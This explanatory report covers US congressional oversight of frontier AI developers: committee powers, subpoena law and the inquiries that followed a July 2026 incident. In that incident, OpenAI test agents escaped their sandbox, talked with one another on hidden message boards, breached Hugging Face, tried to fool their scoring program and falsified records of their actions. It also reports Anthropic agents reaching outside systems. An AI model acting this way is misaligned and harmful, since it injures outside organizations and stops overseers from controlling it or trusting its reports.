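# Congressional oversight of frontier AI developers

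## What is congressional oversight, and what is there to oversee at an AI developer?

Congressional oversight is the work members of the United States Congress do to find out how laws, agencies and industries are functioning, as distinct from writing laws. Most of it happens in committees, small groups of members who ask for briefings, read documents, question witnesses and publish what they learn. Congress now also examines the very young industry of frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

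Strictly defined, oversight covers only the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) defines it as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programs and policies. Congress can examine private companies under a related power, the power to investigate. The Constitution does not mention this power, but the Supreme Court has long held that it comes with the power to legislate, on the reasoning that a legislature cannot write good law about things it does not understand. In 2021 the House wrote into its rules that committees may subpoena any person or entity, "whether governmental, public, or private." An inquiry must still serve a legislative purpose, and a company can argue in court that it does not.

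A single congressional committee can hold an inquiry without the president's approval, whereas a law needs majorities in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. The committee can investigate a developer, publish its findings and propose a bill, but the findings are not binding, and it cannot fine the developer or forbid it to release a model. Direct power over companies lies with agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, writes binding safety rules under powers that Congress gave it by statute, inspects aircraft manufacturers and can ground a plane.

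In most industries, Congress oversees an agency, and the agency oversees the companies. Frontier AI developers get little of that agency oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, tests models and develops voluntary guidance, but Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work with the center voluntarily, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes. A committee that wants to know what happened inside one of these companies mostly has to ask the company.

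The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of congressional oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress routinely inspects a sample of activity, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for a complaint from citizens, interest groups or the press. Police patrol oversight depends on a steady supply of mandatory reports. No federal statute requires AI developers to report on the safety of their models, so Congress is left with fire alarm oversight.

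### Committees, chairs and the minority

Congress divides its work among more than 200 committees and subcommittees, which the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Types and Roles* (2025) sorts into three main types. Standing committees are permanent and are listed in each chamber's rules, which also assign each one its subjects, or jurisdiction. These committees can send bills to the full chamber. The House has 20 and the Senate 16. A chamber creates a select (or special) committee by separate resolution, often for a new subject that cuts across the standing committees. The resolution sets how long the committee lasts and whether it may handle bills or issue subpoenas. Despite its name, the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence works in most ways like a standing committee. Joint committees draw members from both chambers, and the four that exist today carry out studies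 or administrative tasks and do not consider bills.

No congressional committee is devoted to AI. In November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as a would-be rapid-response body for AI failures. But a caucus is an informal group of members, and a company can refuse to answer its questions.

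The party with more seats in a chamber chairs all of that chamber's standing committees. A chair decides what the committee investigates, when it holds hearings, which bills come to a vote and, mostly, which witnesses to invite. On the great majority of House committees, the chair can also issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or hand over documents, without anyone else's approval, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. In the Senate, the Congressional Research Service finds that only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can issue a subpoena without the ranking member's consent. Other Senate chairs need that consent or, as a rule, a committee vote.

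Members of the minority can question witnesses at hearings, and House rules entitle them to call their own witnesses for at least one day. They can also write to companies, publish staff reports, hold unofficial hearings and ask the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to investigate an issue. But they cannot compel anyone to cooperate. A developer that ignores a letter from a ranking member risks bad publicity, whereas a letter from the chair also carries the risk of a subpoena.

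### How a committee asks

The Congressional Research Service calls informal and voluntary methods the "unseen but predominant components" of congressional investigations. An inquiry into an AI company will typically start with a staff briefing, a call or meeting in which company employees explain something to committee staff. The company doesn't have to attend, but anyone who makes a willfully false statement in an investigation under a committee's authority commits a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if they are not under oath. The statute's wording appears broad enough to cover conversations with staff.

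The next step is a voluntary request, a letter that asks questions, lists the documents the committee wants and sets a deadline. The deadline has no legal force, but companies often comply, at least partially, because the committee may one day write the law that governs them and because a subpoena may follow. The weakness of this method is that, as the Supreme Court observed in 1927, volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete."

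In a transcribed interview, committee staff question one witness, usually in private, with a stenographer present. The witness appears voluntarily, normally takes no oath, and can refuse a question or leave. The committee gets a word-for-word record that it can later compare with emails and other witnesses' accounts.

A deposition looks much the same, but the witness is under oath, and a false answer on a material point can be perjury. Staff lawyers can conduct it without any member present, and under recent House rules the majority and the minority question the witness in rounds of equal length. The standing rules of the House authorize only its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform to take depositions. In January 2025 the House extended that authority to almost all standing committees, but only for the two years of that Congress. In the Senate, a handful of committees appear to have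 it, including Commerce and Homeland Security. The Congressional Research Service's list of these committees does not include Judiciary or Banking.

At a hearing, the members themselves question the witness, generally in public and in turns of a few minutes each. Many committees let the chair decide whether to swear in the witness. Even if the witness is sworn in, a perjury case can fail if too few members were present when the witness made the false statement. The required number is two on a House committee and one on most Senate committees.

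A committee can add a subpoena to these steps to order a person to appear at a deposition or hearing, or a company to produce documents. The recipient is then legally required to comply unless they have a valid privilege or other legal ground for refusing. Willful refusal is a misdemeanor that carries a fine and up to a year in jail, although the process from refusal to conviction is long.

### How a developer builds a model

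All these tools give a committee documents and people's accounts of what they did. To use the tools well, the committee needs some idea of which decisions people at an AI company make, and when.

To build a model, developers first gather a very large amount of data, including web pages, books, computer code, images and transcripts. They buy licenses to some of it, pay people to write more and use existing models to generate still more. They remove duplicates and junk, and may deliberately remove other material, such as personal details or papers on making viruses more dangerous. Copyright and privacy are obvious reasons to ask how developers choose their sources and filters. Safety is another, because a model has a harder time learning what its developer left out.

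In the next stage, pretraining, software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The model starts as an enormous set of random numbers. The training program penalizes each prediction based on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, while a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The program then adjusts all the numbers slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens, for weeks or months, on many thousands of specialized chips. The finished numbers, called the model weights, determine how the model behaves, and no engineer wrote them. People at the company do decide how large a run to pay for, how to guard the weights (anyone who copies the file has the model), and whether to start before safeguards are ready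 for what the model might be able to do.

A pretrained model continues text, and it needs further training before it can reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the main model's weights so that it produces answers the second model scores highly. In reinforcement learning on tasks, the model tries a problem many times, such as fixing a faulty program, and the training strengthens whatever behavior led to a passing result, including tampering with the test if the model can pass that way. Developers use the same technique to train agents, which are models that operate tools and take a series of actions towards a goal. Of the six stages, this one may give an investigator the most to examine, because the developer decides what to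 reward, what written rules of conduct to train towards, how strictly to isolate the practice environment from the internet, and what to do when staff notice cheating.

Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find flaws in software, help with a biological weapon or deceive its user. Developers run them during and after training, and sometimes bring in outside testers. A reassuring result may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. So it matters how many days the testers had and whether the company switched off the model's safeguards for them. It also matters a good deal whether managers decided beforehand which result would stop a release. Developers publish a selection of results in a report called a system card. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori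 Trahan (D-Mass.) put out in June 2026 would require the largest developers to disclose before each release which risks they assessed, what they found and what they did about it, Broadband Breakfast reported.

AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it to the public. Employees use it to write code and run experiments, including experiments that help train its successor. There are no customers to notice if something goes wrong, so it is unusually important which systems the agents can reach, what logs the company keeps, who reads them, and who has the authority to shut an agent down. Trahan has been reworking a bill on frontier models to impose disclosure and audit requirements on developers when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize.

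Finally, a company can release a model in several ways. It may offer the model through an app or a paid API, which lets it watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the product. Or it may publish the weights, after which nobody can recall them. It can also give early access to a few customers or to the government, which the White House asked for in an executive order in June 2026. A committee might ask who approved the release date, what objections they had heard, whether a rival's schedule influenced the decision, and whom the company told when something went wrong after release.

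### Who covers AI in December 2026

Those decisions touch copyright, national security, consumer protection and scientific research, and Congress has different committees for each. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a 269-page June draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would have gone to as many as eight House committees if they had filed it as one bill. They split it up instead. The Science Committee approved its share in July. The safety rules for the most powerful models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which went to Energy and Commerce.

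| Part of AI | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules for products, consumer protection, communications | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Federal research and technical standards | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Government use of AI; investigations across subjects | Oversight and Government Reform | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
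| Copyright, competition, criminal law | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Export controls on AI chips | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |
| Military use | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence use and foreign espionage | Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence | Select Committee on Intelligence |

The boundaries between committees are less clear than a table suggests, but they matter because a committee can use its compulsory powers only on subjects within its jurisdiction. House Oversight is the main exception, since House rules let it investigate any matter at any time, even one that belongs to another committee. Chip exports, for example, fall to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. In November 2026 the chair of House Foreign Affairs released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese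 buyers. Senate Banking scheduled a hearing for 3 December, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was preparing to testify. Neither committee would be the natural place to ask how OpenAI tests a model. Some incoming chairs have already lobbied against a select committee on AI to protect their jurisdictions.

As of early December, no federal statute specifically governs how companies train, test or release frontier models. General laws, such as those on fraud, competition and exports, still apply to AI companies. The FRONTIER Act would add independent audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but it remains a bill. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes. In September, Saxena quoted Representative Sam Liccardo,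 a California Democrat, as saying, "I haven't seen a serious AI bill come to the floor yet."

Republicans have chaired the committees of both chambers since January 2025, after winning the House by 220 seats to 215 and the Senate by 53 to 47 in the 2024 elections (Jacobson, 2025, in *The 119th Congress*). Democrats will take over the chairs when the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Because President Trump keeps his veto, NPR expects the new majority to find it easier to investigate than to pass laws (*Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026).

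No committee chair is official yet. In the House, a party panel recommends names, the Democratic members vote, and the full chamber confirms the list. Robert Garcia of California is in line to chair the Oversight Committee, and Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, is in line to chair the Science Committee. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Lofgren names AI among her legislative priorities, but most of her oversight plans concern the administration's cuts to research. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that Spectrum News expects Maria Cantwell of Washington to chair the Senate Commerce Committee again and focus on AI there.

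Unless Senate Commerce changes its rules in January, she will still need the consent of the committee's senior Republican, or a committee vote, to subpoena an AI company. Garcia will only have to consult the senior Republican on his committee before issuing a subpoena.

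## What did Congress learn about the Hugging Face attack of July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. Over the next two months, members of Congress sent OpenAI at least six requests for information or access, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing. These efforts produced fairly little, and almost everything members know about the attack comes from two public reports of 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by outside researchers who worked on OpenAI's terms.

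### The attack

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible. The agents had been taking a cybersecurity test with their usual safeguards lowered, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They found a way onto the internet, entered Hugging Face's systems and took data. MeriTalk reported that they also got into accounts on four other public services, though OpenAI found no evidence of wider effects there.

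*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a timeline based on OpenAI's own account. Agents that were supposed to work alone first left messages for one another on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May but, by the company's account, did not understand what it implied. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests in July, and the agents quickly set up their message board again. Between 10 and 12 July, they found and used credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the breach the next day, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach.

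Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. In three incidents during cybersecurity tests, one of its Claude models had reached the internet and gained "unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations," as quoted by MeriTalk. Congress has also asked Anthropic about these incidents, but much less persistently.

### The first requests

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met lawmakers in Washington in late July and discussed the breach, according to The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026). The first formal request appears to be a letter of 31 July from Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat. The letter, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), asked for a briefing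 but set no deadline and requested no documents. On the same day, the advocacy group Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026).

The office of Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent three letters on 10 August. Casar and Representative Doris Matsui led the letter to OpenAI, and 27 other House Democrats signed it. It contained 23 questions, most with several parts, and set a deadline of 24 August. The signers also asked OpenAI to release the incident logs to the public.

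The members' questions, which the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) published in full, were technically informed. The members asked for the exact task prompt and scoring incentives that OpenAI gave the agents, and for the models' written reasoning. They asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on which abilities require which safeguards, and who decided this and when. They asked how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They also asked about a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and finished by asking what OpenAI still did not know.

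A few of the questions were weaker. For example, the members asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" no repeat of the attack. No developer can honestly promise that, so the question invites either a dishonest promise or a public relations statement.

A second letter, with more than 20 signatures, put similar questions to Anthropic. The third went to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, a Republican. Casar, Ramirez and 17 other members asked him to work with committees to schedule immediate hearings where Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would testify under oath. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the request had to go to Johnson because Democrats, as the minority, could not call an official hearing or issue a subpoena. Johnson had met Altman in June and described the meeting as very productive.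 His spokesman did not respond when MeriTalk asked about the letter.

### What the two reports contain

OpenAI missed the 24 August deadline and published a 37-page technical report two days later. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that the company used only internally, and acknowledges that its models took actions at odds with the goals of their assigned tasks. Drawing on the full report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

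In the full report, OpenAI also argues that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. If so, OpenAI was watching some of its most capable agents less closely than the ones it sells. The company promised tighter network controls for its research systems, more monitoring of models' written reasoning and a central process for handling incidents.

The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what three outside researchers could establish in six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models in cooperation with their developers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another research organization, joined them under contract. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it did accept free use of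 OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to run the analysis.

The researchers were to make a single two-day visit at the end of July. After they questioned how OpenAI had put the data together, the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August. It invited them again on 15 and 16 August, after they complained that the data was incomplete, and gave them a fuller set. Their two main sources were a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

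OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and roughly 1,200 of them used the board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given a task that, by mistake, had no valid solution. They worked together to try to fool the automated program that would score them. The researchers concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some agents recognized that the attack lay outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

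A committee that obtained the logs would therefore be reading records that some of the agents had tampered with.

### What the researchers could not examine

OpenAI set the scope of the review by Wijk and colleagues. The official window ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later, which probably explains why members of Congress have described the window differently. The scope excluded the May incidents, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

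Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, later wrote that the researchers also couldn't query the internal model at the center of the attack, which was involved in 95% of the agents' attack activity. They could read what the model had done but couldn't test whether it would do the same in a similar situation. METR has since argued that a thorough investigation requires the ability to run such tests, along with complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

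Three people had six days to analyze more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable." Their data also lacked a small fraction of the activity connected with the attack.

The researchers and OpenAI agreed at the start that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in their private report to the company. They paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes in response. They state that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

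In a footnote, the researchers acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outside researchers in. They write that this pressure affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

I would not dismiss the assessment on these grounds, and neither should Congress.

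The transcripts are strong evidence of what the agents did in that one week, but they contain much less about what people at OpenAI knew, decided or ignored, which is what a committee can hold someone responsible for.

### The answer of 31 August

OpenAI replied to Casar on 31 August, a week late. According to the follow-up letter that Casar (2026) sent two days later, the reply relied largely on already public material: a conference presentation, a blog post, the METR and Redwood assessment, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. It did not include the logs. Casar called the reply "insufficient," listed nine matters he considered unanswered, and set a new deadline of 15 September. OpenAI may well judge its answers more favorably.

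OpenAI announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood were assessing the incident and that their work would feed into a technical report. Casar first wrote twelve days later, so the letters did not start the investigation either. Pressure from Congress may have made the report fuller, but there is no public evidence that it did.

Anthropic also replied in part. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) criticizes the company for withholding its logs and not fully answering most of the questions. Casar most wanted to know how often Anthropic's internal models had exceeded their authorized limits in the past year.

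OpenAI says it has already been open. "We conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report on what happened," a spokesperson told Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. The claim has some merit. Few companies publish dozens of pages on their own security failures within six weeks, and OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand unredacted transcripts though no law required it to.

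Casar replied that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access are no substitute for public release. He is right that a company that chooses the investigators, the dates and the redactions can leave out the worst parts without lying. But publishing the complete logs of a successful hack would show other people how to carry one out. A committee could avoid that risk by reading the logs in confidence. Casar had asked for publication, which made it easier for OpenAI to refuse.

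### The senators' letters

Hawley's letter of 9 September came closer to a conventional investigation. He chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on disaster management, and he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He also asked the company to send the subcommittee internal policies, source code, logs, staff communications, incident records and the agreements governing the outside researchers' work. The request was voluntary despite the word "investigation," and Hawley could not issue a subpoena on his own.

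Hawley's central charge, as MeriTalk reported it, was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving but "let the evaluations continue anyway." The published evidence supports part of this. OpenAI acknowledges that a team saw unauthorized behavior in late May, and Casar, drawing on the August reports, wrote that the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. But OpenAI maintains that its staff did not understand the May episode at the time, and a security alert does not prove that anyone with authority read it. Emails and chat messages from those weeks could settle what OpenAI knew. The outside researchers did not investigate when OpenAI became aware of the behavior, so Hawley's charge remains an allegation.

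Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman on the same day with seven questions and asked for answers by 24 September (Blumenthal, 2026). He cited outside researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice, whether it had denied METR and Redwood any data, and when it had told its board's Safety and Security Committee. He also asked why OpenAI had then released GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that it described as harder to monitor.

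Blumenthal's footnotes cite the METR assessment, *The New York Times*, the researchers' website, a discussion forum and two posts on X. He was investigating the company with roughly the same sources as an attentive member of the public.

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the risks of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). This would have given the information to people with the technical training to use it, but Congress would have depended on the agencies to pass on what they found.

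### After the deadlines

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, describes testimony from Chris Painter, METR's president, and mentions no witness from OpenAI. Painter told the senators that agents now do too much work, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked for more public information about incidents. Hawley argued that developers should be liable for the harm their agents cause. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

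There is no public sign that OpenAI has answered Hawley's 16 questions. News coverage from October and November shows no later hearing on the attack and no congressional subpoena to OpenAI. The company may have responded to the subcommittee privately, since neither side has to announce a response.

OpenAI received a subpoena from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, not from Congress. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The Federal Trade Commission is running an industry-wide inquiry, and attorneys general from 15 states are also seeking information about the attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Congress has shown that it can question a technology executive at length. Two House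 committees questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December, though about chips and China, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

The table lists the main questions alongside the public record on each. Many of the gaps in the last column come from Casar's list of 2 September.

| What members asked | What is public | What remains unknown |
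|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI notice? | A team saw unauthorized behavior in late May; security staff connected later activity to Hugging Face on 20 July | Who knew about the earlier warnings, and who let the tests continue |
| Which models took part? | Mainly an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol and others | How OpenAI had classified their risks, and whether the required safeguards were in place |
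| Why did the agents attack? | Mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, in the outside researchers' judgment | The exact prompt and scoring incentives, and what in training led to the behavior |
| Will OpenAI release the logs? | Short excerpts and paraphrases | The full logs |
| How often have agents escaped? | Earlier episodes in May and June; in September OpenAI also disclosed unexpected contact with US government websites | The total number |
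| Had monitoring been disconnected in earlier tests? | Reuters reported that it had | OpenAI's account of each case |
| What did the agents take? | Data from Hugging Face, and access to accounts on four other services | What became of the data and credentials |
| Whom did OpenAI tell? | Affected organizations, according to the company | Whether it gave information to law enforcement or any agency, and when |

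OpenAI could easily fill some of these gaps. It presumably has the task prompt, the date it classified the internal model, and the name of whoever approved the July tests. But it may not know the total number of escapes. It was still reviewing its models' past activity in the autumn, and the agents had spent weeks posting on outside websites.

Hawley will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take over the Senate on 3 January. But Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, and its likely next chair, Robert Garcia, could take up the 23 questions and subpoena OpenAI for answers.

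## What can a subpoena make an AI company hand over?

If Robert Garcia subpoenas OpenAI in January, the company will have few strong legal grounds for refusing. A committee can demand almost any record relevant to a law Congress might pass, and a company can't refuse just because the record is confidential. But the case law is old and sparse, and no court appears to have ruled on a congressional demand for an AI model or its logs. Companies and committees usually negotiate. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations*, says it "seldom makes sense to litigate" these disputes.

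### The cases behind the power

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the power to investigate, "with process to enforce it," comes with the power to legislate. A Senate committee was examining why the attorney general had not prosecuted people involved in Teapot Dome, a scandal over oil leases, and it demanded testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court blocked the demand because it concluded that the committee was really trying to establish the attorney general's guilt. The Supreme Court reversed. Because Congress could pass laws about how the Justice Department works, the Court presumed that the Senate wanted the information for that purpose.

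Two Supreme Court cases came out of the anti-communist investigations of the 1950s. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court threw out a witness's contempt conviction because the House committee had not made clear what it was investigating, so he couldn't tell which questions were relevant. It added that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure." In *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), the Court upheld a contempt conviction. It said that judges must weigh a witness's First Amendment rights against Congress's need for the answer, but should not examine members' motives when Congress is acting within its powers.

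In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an organization sued to stop a Senate subcommittee from getting the organization's bank records. The Supreme Court refused to intervene because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause shields members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work. It also accepted that an inquiry, like any research, may produce nothing.

The Congressional Research Service covers these cases in its oversight manual. Together they set four conditions for a valid subpoena:

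- The chamber has given the committee authority over the subject, and the committee has followed the chamber's rules and its own.
- The inquiry has a legislative purpose, meaning that it concerns a subject on which Congress could pass a law. The committee doesn't need to have a bill in mind.
- The questions and documents are pertinent to that subject, and the witness can tell what the subject is.
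- The demand respects the recipient's constitutional rights.

In most cases where witnesses beat Congress, the committee had made a mistake about its own authority or procedure. In *United States v. Rumely* (1953), for example, a committee with authority over "lobbying activities" had demanded information from a seller of political books who was trying to influence only the public. In *Gojack v. United States* (1966), a committee had never held the majority vote that its own rules required before any major investigation.

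The House Oversight Committee can investigate any subject, so it is unlikely to make a mistake about jurisdiction. It cited that authority in May 2026, when it asked OpenAI for all documents since 2015 about the audit committee that reviews conflicts of interest among the company's directors and officers (House Oversight Committee, 2026). The request was voluntary, but House Oversight would cite the same authority for a subpoena.

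Legislative purpose should also be easy to show. How a company trains and tests frontier models is plainly a subject for legislation, since members have already introduced bills on it. Courts still say Congress has no general power to pry into private affairs, and they have presumed its good faith most readily when it investigates the government. But the Washington Legal Foundation (2024), a free-market legal group, warns potential targets that a committee with a valid legislative purpose can investigate "almost anything."

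However, Congress can't use a subpoena to put a company on trial. Senator Hawley accuses OpenAI of knowingly letting its tests continue while its agents misbehaved. A committee chair couldn't properly demand records solely to punish OpenAI for that, but could demand the same records to decide whether the law should require companies to halt or report such tests. Courts rarely question whether the stated reason is the real one.

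### Does the stricter test for presidents protect companies?

In April 2019, three House committees issued subpoenas to two banks and to Mazars, Donald Trump's accounting firm, for years of his financial records. Trump sued to stop the firms from complying. In *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* (2020), seven Supreme Court justices found that the lower courts had been wrong to treat these like ordinary subpoenas. For subpoenas of a president's papers, they told judges to consider whether Congress could reasonably get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than it needs to be, how good the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how much the subpoena burdens the president.

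Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that Congress and the president are rival branches of government, and that the president is the only person who makes up a whole branch. Without limits, Congress could use subpoenas to harass him or gain power at his expense. The Congressional Research Service reads the four factors as a test for presidential records and finds no sign that the Court meant to change the rules for anyone else. A company such as OpenAI could still ask a judge to apply the four factors, but it would be arguing against the Court's reasoning, because it is not a branch of government.

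The factors might still apply to some documents that an AI company holds. The 2019 subpoenas went to private firms, and the Supreme Court said that a demand for the president's information creates a conflict between the branches no matter who holds the information. If a committee demanded OpenAI's correspondence with President Trump about giving the government early access to new models, Trump could argue that the stricter test applies. Nobody knows whether he would win, because the Court has not said whether the test covers a president's official records as well as his personal ones.

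A committee chair can prepare for this kind of argument with little effort. According to the D.C. Circuit (2022), after the Supreme Court sent the Mazars case back, the Oversight Committee's chairwoman wrote a detailed explanation of the subpoena's legislative purposes and how it met the new test. The law doesn't require a chair to write such an explanation before subpoenaing an AI company, but doing so would make the subpoena harder to challenge.

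### Who can issue one

Most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, while most Senate chairs need the ranking member's consent or a vote. Both chambers' rules also give subcommittees subpoena power, and a valid subcommittee subpoena has the same force as one from the full chamber.

Hawley's subcommittee can subpoena OpenAI only if its ranking member agrees or Hawley wins a vote. Failing both, he could still try to persuade the chair of the full Homeland Security Committee to issue the subpoena, which only requires notifying the ranking member. This is the simplest way for the Senate to subpoena OpenAI, and a Democrat will become chair in January.

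### The company's objections

A company generally can't sue to block a congressional subpoena in advance. It has to refuse to comply, then make its case if Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. But it can sue when a committee subpoenas someone else who holds its records. If a committee subpoenaed the cloud provider that stores OpenAI's logs, OpenAI could sue the provider to stop it from complying, as Trump did when a committee subpoenaed his accountants.

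OpenAI would probably object first that the material contains trade secrets. It already cited intellectual property when it limited how much the METR and Redwood researchers could quote. The objection is legally weak because, according to the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, a committee's legislative needs can override it. It is more useful in negotiations, and Crowell & Moring lists private review by the committee among the arrangements a company might get to protect its trade secrets.

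Attorney-client privilege, the right under judge-made common law to keep communications with one's lawyers confidential, is harder to assess. Congress has not consistently accepted it. Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries* explains that each committee decides for itself which common-law privileges to honor. But in the Mazars opinion, Roberts wrote that people who receive congressional subpoenas "have long been understood" to keep such privileges. The ruling didn't depend on that sentence, so lawyers disagree about how much it changed.

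In a law journal article, David Rapallo suggests a narrower reading. He thinks Roberts meant that someone who obeys a congressional subpoena can still claim the privilege in other proceedings. On that reading, OpenAI might have to show a committee its lawyers' memo on the Hugging Face attack, but could still try to withhold it from California's attorney general. This reading also gives a company a reason to prefer a subpoena to a voluntary request, because it's easier for the company to argue that it hasn't given up a privilege if it was forced to comply. No court has settled which reading is right.

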